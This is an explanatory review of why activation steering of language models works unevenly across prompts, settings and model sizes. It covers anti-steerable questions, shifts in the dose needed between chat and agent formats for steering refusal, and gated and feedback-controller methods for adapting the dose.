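Suppose that ten prompts each switch abruptly from never producing a behaviour to always producing it. One prompt switches at each of the doses 2, 3, 7 and 8, and two switch at each of 4, 5 and 6. Suppose also that the text for each prompt breaks down at 1.5 times its switching dose.

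| Dose | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts past their switching dose | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Past it and still coherent | 0% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 40% | 40% | 50% | 40% |

The first row of results forms a smooth S-shaped curve with a midpoint dose of about 4.5, although no single prompt responds smoothly. At a dose of 5, the average of 60 percent means that six prompts always show the behaviour and four never do. The last row shows that every prompt has a usable range of doses, but no fixed dose works on more than half of the prompts.

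### Prompts that move the wrong way

Steering can also backfire on some prompts even when it works on average. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this for individual questions, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, with seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured each question's steerability by how fast the intended answer's lead in logits grows with the coefficient, the same slope that Bhattarai and Alhanai later used. A question with a negative slope is "anti-steerable", meaning that adding the vector makes the intended answer less likely.

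Every behaviour had some anti-steerable questions, on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect, and for several behaviours they made up almost half. For some behaviours, the slopes formed two separate clusters, one of them negative. A useless vector could make about half the questions anti-steerable, since small random shifts go up as often as down, but random shifts around zero would not produce two separate clusters.

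The answer format was part of the explanation. Suppose a vector raises the intended answer by 0.5 logits relative to the other, but also raises whichever answer has the letter B by 2. When the intended answer is B, its lead grows by 2.5, and when it is A, its lead shrinks by 1.5. If A and B are intended equally often, the average effect is a gain of 0.5, even though the vector reduces the intended answer's lead on half the questions. Tan and colleagues found biases of this kind even though they had balanced the letters in the examples used to build each vector. For some behaviours, the letters, or "Yes" and "No", accounted for much of the variation between questions, but for others most of it remained unexplained.

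The pattern has held up in later work. In Braun's test, the share of anti-steerable questions ran from 29 to 43 percent, depending on the kind of prompt used to build the vector. The different vectors mostly agreed on which behaviours were easy to steer, with many correlations above 0.8. They agreed much less on individual questions, and some pairs of vectors were negatively correlated. A question that resists one vector may therefore respond to another, so an experimenter can't simply make a list of difficult questions and avoid them. (Braun used the same Llama model and the same source of questions as Tan's group, so this is a replication under very similar conditions.)

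Billa found several types of failure with one-word answers. In 30 to 90 percent of failures, depending on the model family, the prompt's activation already pointed away from the concept direction. Billa attributes these failures to the model not encoding the concept for that prompt. In another 10 to 35 percent, the prompts looked just like successful ones and the target word ranked second to fifth, so a somewhat larger dose might have been enough.

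A geometric theory suggests that some of this variation will remain however good the vector is. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a model has more concepts than dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. Suppose a prompt's activation must change by (2, 0) to express a concept fluently. That change might be the sum of the target concept's direction, (1, 1), and another concept's direction, (1, −1), or the two directions might be swapped. A steering vector of (1, 0.5) leans towards the target concept in the first case and towards the other concept in the second, although the required change is the same in both.

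Gao, Zhang and colleagues prove that the required change alone does not determine which case applies, and report finding the predicted structure across 100 concepts. The proof doesn't rule out predicting the outcome from other measurements, such as the activations during the first few steered tokens. The result is also hard to use in advance, because the required change depends on a fluent answer the model hasn't written yet.

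### When the instructions change

Tan and colleagues also tested whether steering vectors still worked after they added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompts tended to remain so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Steering had a smaller effect on average under the new instructions, particularly in Qwen. Vectors also tended to carry over less well the more the new instructions changed the unsteered model's behaviour, though the correlation was weak (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen). This matters because people often want to use steering where the model's usual behaviour is far from the one they want.

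A rank correlation compares the order of the behaviours, so it can be high even if every behaviour needs a new dose. The slope may fall in a new setting because the vector's full effect is smaller there, or because the same effect takes a larger dose. Distinguishing the two requires a sweep of doses that reaches the plateau.

### From chat to an agent

Pinto ran such sweeps in six models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, steering refusal up or down. Each model received the same 200 requests, word for word, in an ordinary chat and in an agent format, where it alternated between written reasoning and calls to dummy tools. The chat system prompt had a line about compliance that the agent prompt lacked, which may account for some of the difference between the settings.

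These are the midpoint doses (those that give half the full effect) for steering towards refusal, in each model's own coefficients:

| Model | Chat | Agent | Difference (95% interval) | Agent dose as a share of chat dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8 | 5.9 | +1.0 (0.8 to 1.3) | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | −12.4 (−13.7 to −10.9) | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | −0.2 (−1.3 to 0.8) | 99% |
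| Gemma 3 12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | −886 (−945 to −806) | 62% |

The shift in Gemma is proportionally almost the same as the shift in Qwen2.5-7B. It looks very large only because Gemma's coefficients are so large.

Differences of this size could make a dose chosen in chat steer an agent much more strongly or weakly than intended. If the curves had a steepness of 4 in both settings, the dose that gives half the full effect in chat would give 87 percent of the full effect in the Qwen2.5-7B agent and only 32 percent in the Llama agent.

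The plateaus, by contrast, differed by at most 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the six cases that passed Pinto's checks, two of which involved steering away from refusal. He doesn't conclude that steering is equally effective in both settings, because a plateau can coincide with a floor or ceiling and doesn't measure whether the replies are coherent.

The upward shift of the midpoint in an agent is the least certain result, since it appears only in Llama. When Pinto dropped the highest doses, where the refusal direction no longer clearly outperformed random ones, the estimate became 1.35 with an interval from −0.03 to 1.59. His criteria for including a case also made upward shifts harder to observe than downward ones.

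### Why one ratio of effects misleads

Researchers often summarise the difference between settings as a single ratio, the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat at the same dose. In Pinto's data for Qwen2.5-7B, this ratio varied with the dose, from 10.05 to 0.84.

Two idealised curves show why. Give both a plateau of 100 percent, a baseline of zero and a steepness of 4, and let them differ only in their midpoints, 33 in chat and 20.6 in the agent:

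| Dose | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in chat | 0.8% | 11.9% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| Effect in the agent | 5.3% | 47.0% | 93.4% | 99.6% |
| Ratio | 6.3 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 1.02 |

Every ratio in the table comes from the same shift in the midpoint. At low doses the chat curve has barely begun to rise, so dividing by it gives a large ratio. At high doses both curves are near the plateau, so the ratio is close to 1. The real ratio could also drop below 1, for example if the agent refused more often before steering and so had less room to change.

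The ratio can also be near 1 when a model's midpoint has moved. Llama's ratio was 1.00 at a dose of 9, and Qwen2.5-7B's was 1.04 at a dose of 53, although their midpoints had moved in opposite directions.

### A shift that came from broken text

Fitted midpoints can also be misleading. When OLMo-2-7B was steered towards refusal, the fitted midpoint was 16.7 in chat and 37.1 in the agent. This difference of +20.4 would have been the largest upward shift in the study, but the agent's midpoint came from the falling curve described earlier, which the program fitted because the agent's text had collapsed.

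The way the program handled incoherent replies made this worse. At a dose of 43, none of the 200 chat replies was coherent, so the program left that dose out of the chat curve. It kept the dose in the agent curve because two agent replies were coherent. Two replies were too few to estimate the uncertainty, so the program used the smallest uncertainty it allowed, which gave the least reliable dose as much weight as the most reliable ones.

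When Pinto instead looked for the dose at which the response first crossed 0.5, the shift was −3.6. He concludes that no shift can be identified from the data in this case, and he doesn't treat −3.6 as the corrected answer. Excluding the case weakened his claim that midpoints move in both directions.

### Explanations and predictions that failed

Converting Llama's midpoints to doses relative to the length of the residual stream widens the gap between the settings from 21 to about 36 percent, so this change of unit does not remove the problem. In the five cases that Pinto checked, the residual stream was 9 to 14 percent shorter in the agent than in chat. The same coefficient was therefore a larger relative dose in the agent, which should have lowered every midpoint there, including Llama's.

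He tested two other explanations, and both also predicted the opposite of what happened in Llama. Before steering, the stream was less opposed to the refusal direction in the agent than in chat (a cosine of −0.18 against −0.33), so the agent should have needed a smaller push. Each unit of the coefficient also moved Llama's activations about 19 percent further in the agent than in chat. Relative dose is still the best unit for comparing models, but using it does not ensure that a dose set in one task will work in another.

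Pinto also tried to predict the shift without running the sweep. A measurement of each model's sensitivity to small pushes ranked the shifts perfectly in the first four models, and again when he had five. Before testing Gemma 3 12B, he recorded a prediction that its midpoint would rise in the agent, and that the rise would be the largest of all relative to the length of the stream, but the midpoint fell by 38 percent. With only four or five models, a perfect ranking can easily occur by chance, especially after trying several measurements.

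Linear accessibility, Billa's measure of how well the model's output step can decode a concept, did far worse. Its squared error on four models was over 300 times that of guessing the average shift. Billa proposed it only for predicting where steering works within one setting. For now, the only dependable method is to sweep the doses again in the setting where the model will be used, as Pinto recommends.

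### Do larger models have a narrower usable range?

A dose might also fail to carry over to larger models because no dose works on them. The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that the range between too little steering and too much may disappear as models improve. On this argument, a capable model will detect and correct the effects of weak steering, while strong steering will still make it incoherent.

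One experiment tested whether steering could make Gemma 3 models of several sizes call the caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. The steering vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and "hawk" in a single sentence. Five simple Python problems tested for damage. The smaller models said "owl" at doses that left their coding fairly intact, but the larger ones became incoherent before they said it. The three smallest models came out in the same order on two more questions, one about geography and one about planets.

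The author presents this small experiment as pointing out a possible problem, not solving it. A vector from one pair of words is noisy, and a noisy vector breaks the text at a smaller push along the concept. The task is also unusually hard. The author suspects that larger models store well-known facts more redundantly, which would make false answers difficult to induce but wouldn't make flattery or formality harder. Gemma 3 is also an odd choice for a general claim, since the 4-billion-parameter version collapsed at a much smaller rotation than any other model in Hongliang Liu's comparison.

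Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, report a similar decline with size. They steered the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter chat models on multiple-choice questions about refusal, one layer at a time, and fitted the largest effect y to the number of parameters x, in billions:

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

The formula gives about 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for the 13-billion and 0.08 for the 70-billion, so nearly all the decline comes between the two smallest models. A curve with three adjustable numbers can usually pass through any three points that fall in this way, so the fit is not evidence for an exponential law. The bigger models may also have needed larger steering vectors, which Ali and colleagues left for future work. They measured the size of the effect but not the usable range.

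Other evidence on model size is mixed. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models are not necessarily easier to steer and that effectiveness varies unevenly with size. In the Qwen3 models that Wu, Zhao and Chen tested, larger models seemed easier to steer until the researchers corrected the unit of dose. A commenter on the blog post tried a different steering method on Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters and saw no clear limit.

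Some large models can clearly be steered. The post cites signs that Llama 3.3 70B recovers from steering, but Jalal-Kamali controlled clarifying questions in that same model without loss of fluency. The usable dose range may still be narrower than in a smaller Llama. Testing this would require measuring both ends of the range across models of the same family, in relative doses, for several behaviours and with well-estimated vectors.

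### Adapting the dose to the input

If prompts need different doses, the obvious remedy is to vary the dose. Written instructions may already work this way. *Steer Like the LLM* treats an instruction in the prompt as a form of activation steering whose strength differs from token to token.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate that turns the dose up or down at each token. For ordinary addition, their method amounts to

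h′ = h + p(h)αv, where p(h) = σ(θ·h + b)

Here σ is the S-shaped function used earlier, and θ and b are learned separately for each layer. The gate p(h) is a classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the text so far contains the thing to be removed. If α is 10, a token with a gate of 0.9 gets a dose of 9, and one with a gate of 0.05 gets 0.5. The researchers trained each gate to distinguish 32 toxic sentences from 32 harmless ones, after compressing the activations to five numbers to keep the classifier from fitting noise.

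They then compared the lowest toxicity each method could reach while raising perplexity by no more than 5 percent and lowering MMLU by no more than 3 percent. These are the shares of toxic completions for difference-of-means steering:

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Fixed dose | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Dose scaled by the gate | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

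The gate helped in all three models and barely changed MMLU scores. It helped because it leaves harmless text alone, which allows a higher dose where the text is toxic.

In an example that used bananas in place of toxic content, the gate prevented needless steering, but the text could still become incoherent when steering was on. Steering away from bananas at a fixed dose turned a fairy tale about an old man and his sons into a passage about computer code. With the gate, and α twice as high, the fairy tale continued normally. But given a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, the gated model wrote that the monkey "lives in the file".

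This is because the gate estimates whether a concept is present, not how large a push a particular prompt can take. In the ten-prompt example, it could leave alone the prompts that need no steering, but it could not tell a prompt that switches at 2 from one that switches at 8, so someone still has to choose α. A gate that detects an unwanted concept is also little help in introducing an absent one, unless a different classifier decides where that concept belongs.

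Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, borrow their method from engineering. A feedback controller measures the gap between a system's state and its target and uses the gap to set the next correction. They define the gap at layer k, r(k), as the average activation for the wanted behaviour minus the average for the unwanted one, after steering at the earlier layers. The vector to add is

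u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i × (sum of all earlier gaps) + K_d (r(k) − r(k−1))

The first term is ordinary difference-of-means steering. By itself it tends not to close the gap fully, because the correction shrinks along with the gap. The second term keeps adding to the correction while a gap persists, and the third reduces the correction when the gap is closing quickly. Suppose the gaps at three layers have lengths of 4, 3 and 2 in the same direction, and the three constants are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. The correction at the third layer is then 2 + 0.7 − 0.05 = 2.65, where ordinary steering would add 2.

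In Gemma 2 2B, toxicity was 4.17 percent without steering, 0.68 percent with the first term alone and 0.51 percent with all three terms. In Llama 3 8B, the figures were 5.80, 1.21 and 0.72 percent. Most of the reduction came from the first term. The further gains were no larger than the margins reported for all three terms, ±0.21 points for Gemma and ±0.49 for Llama. Using all three terms also raised Gemma's perplexity on Wikipedia slightly, from 14.92 to 15.22, but lowered Llama's.

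Nguyen and colleagues calculate the gaps for their feedback method from averages over the training examples, so every new prompt gets the same set of vectors. The corrections run from layer to layer, not from token to token, and the method doesn't monitor the model's reply or adjust the dose during it. It therefore makes the average response more accurate but leaves the variation between prompts untouched. It also replaces one constant with three. The researchers tuned these one at a time and acknowledge that their choices may not be the best.

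In Yang and colleagues' comparison, methods that learned how to intervene tended to balance effect and side effects better than those that used a fixed procedure. The field still lacks a method that measures the behaviour and coherence of each reply as the model writes it and adjusts the dose accordingly. Such a method would need measures of both that are fast enough to run during generation and reliable after only a few words.
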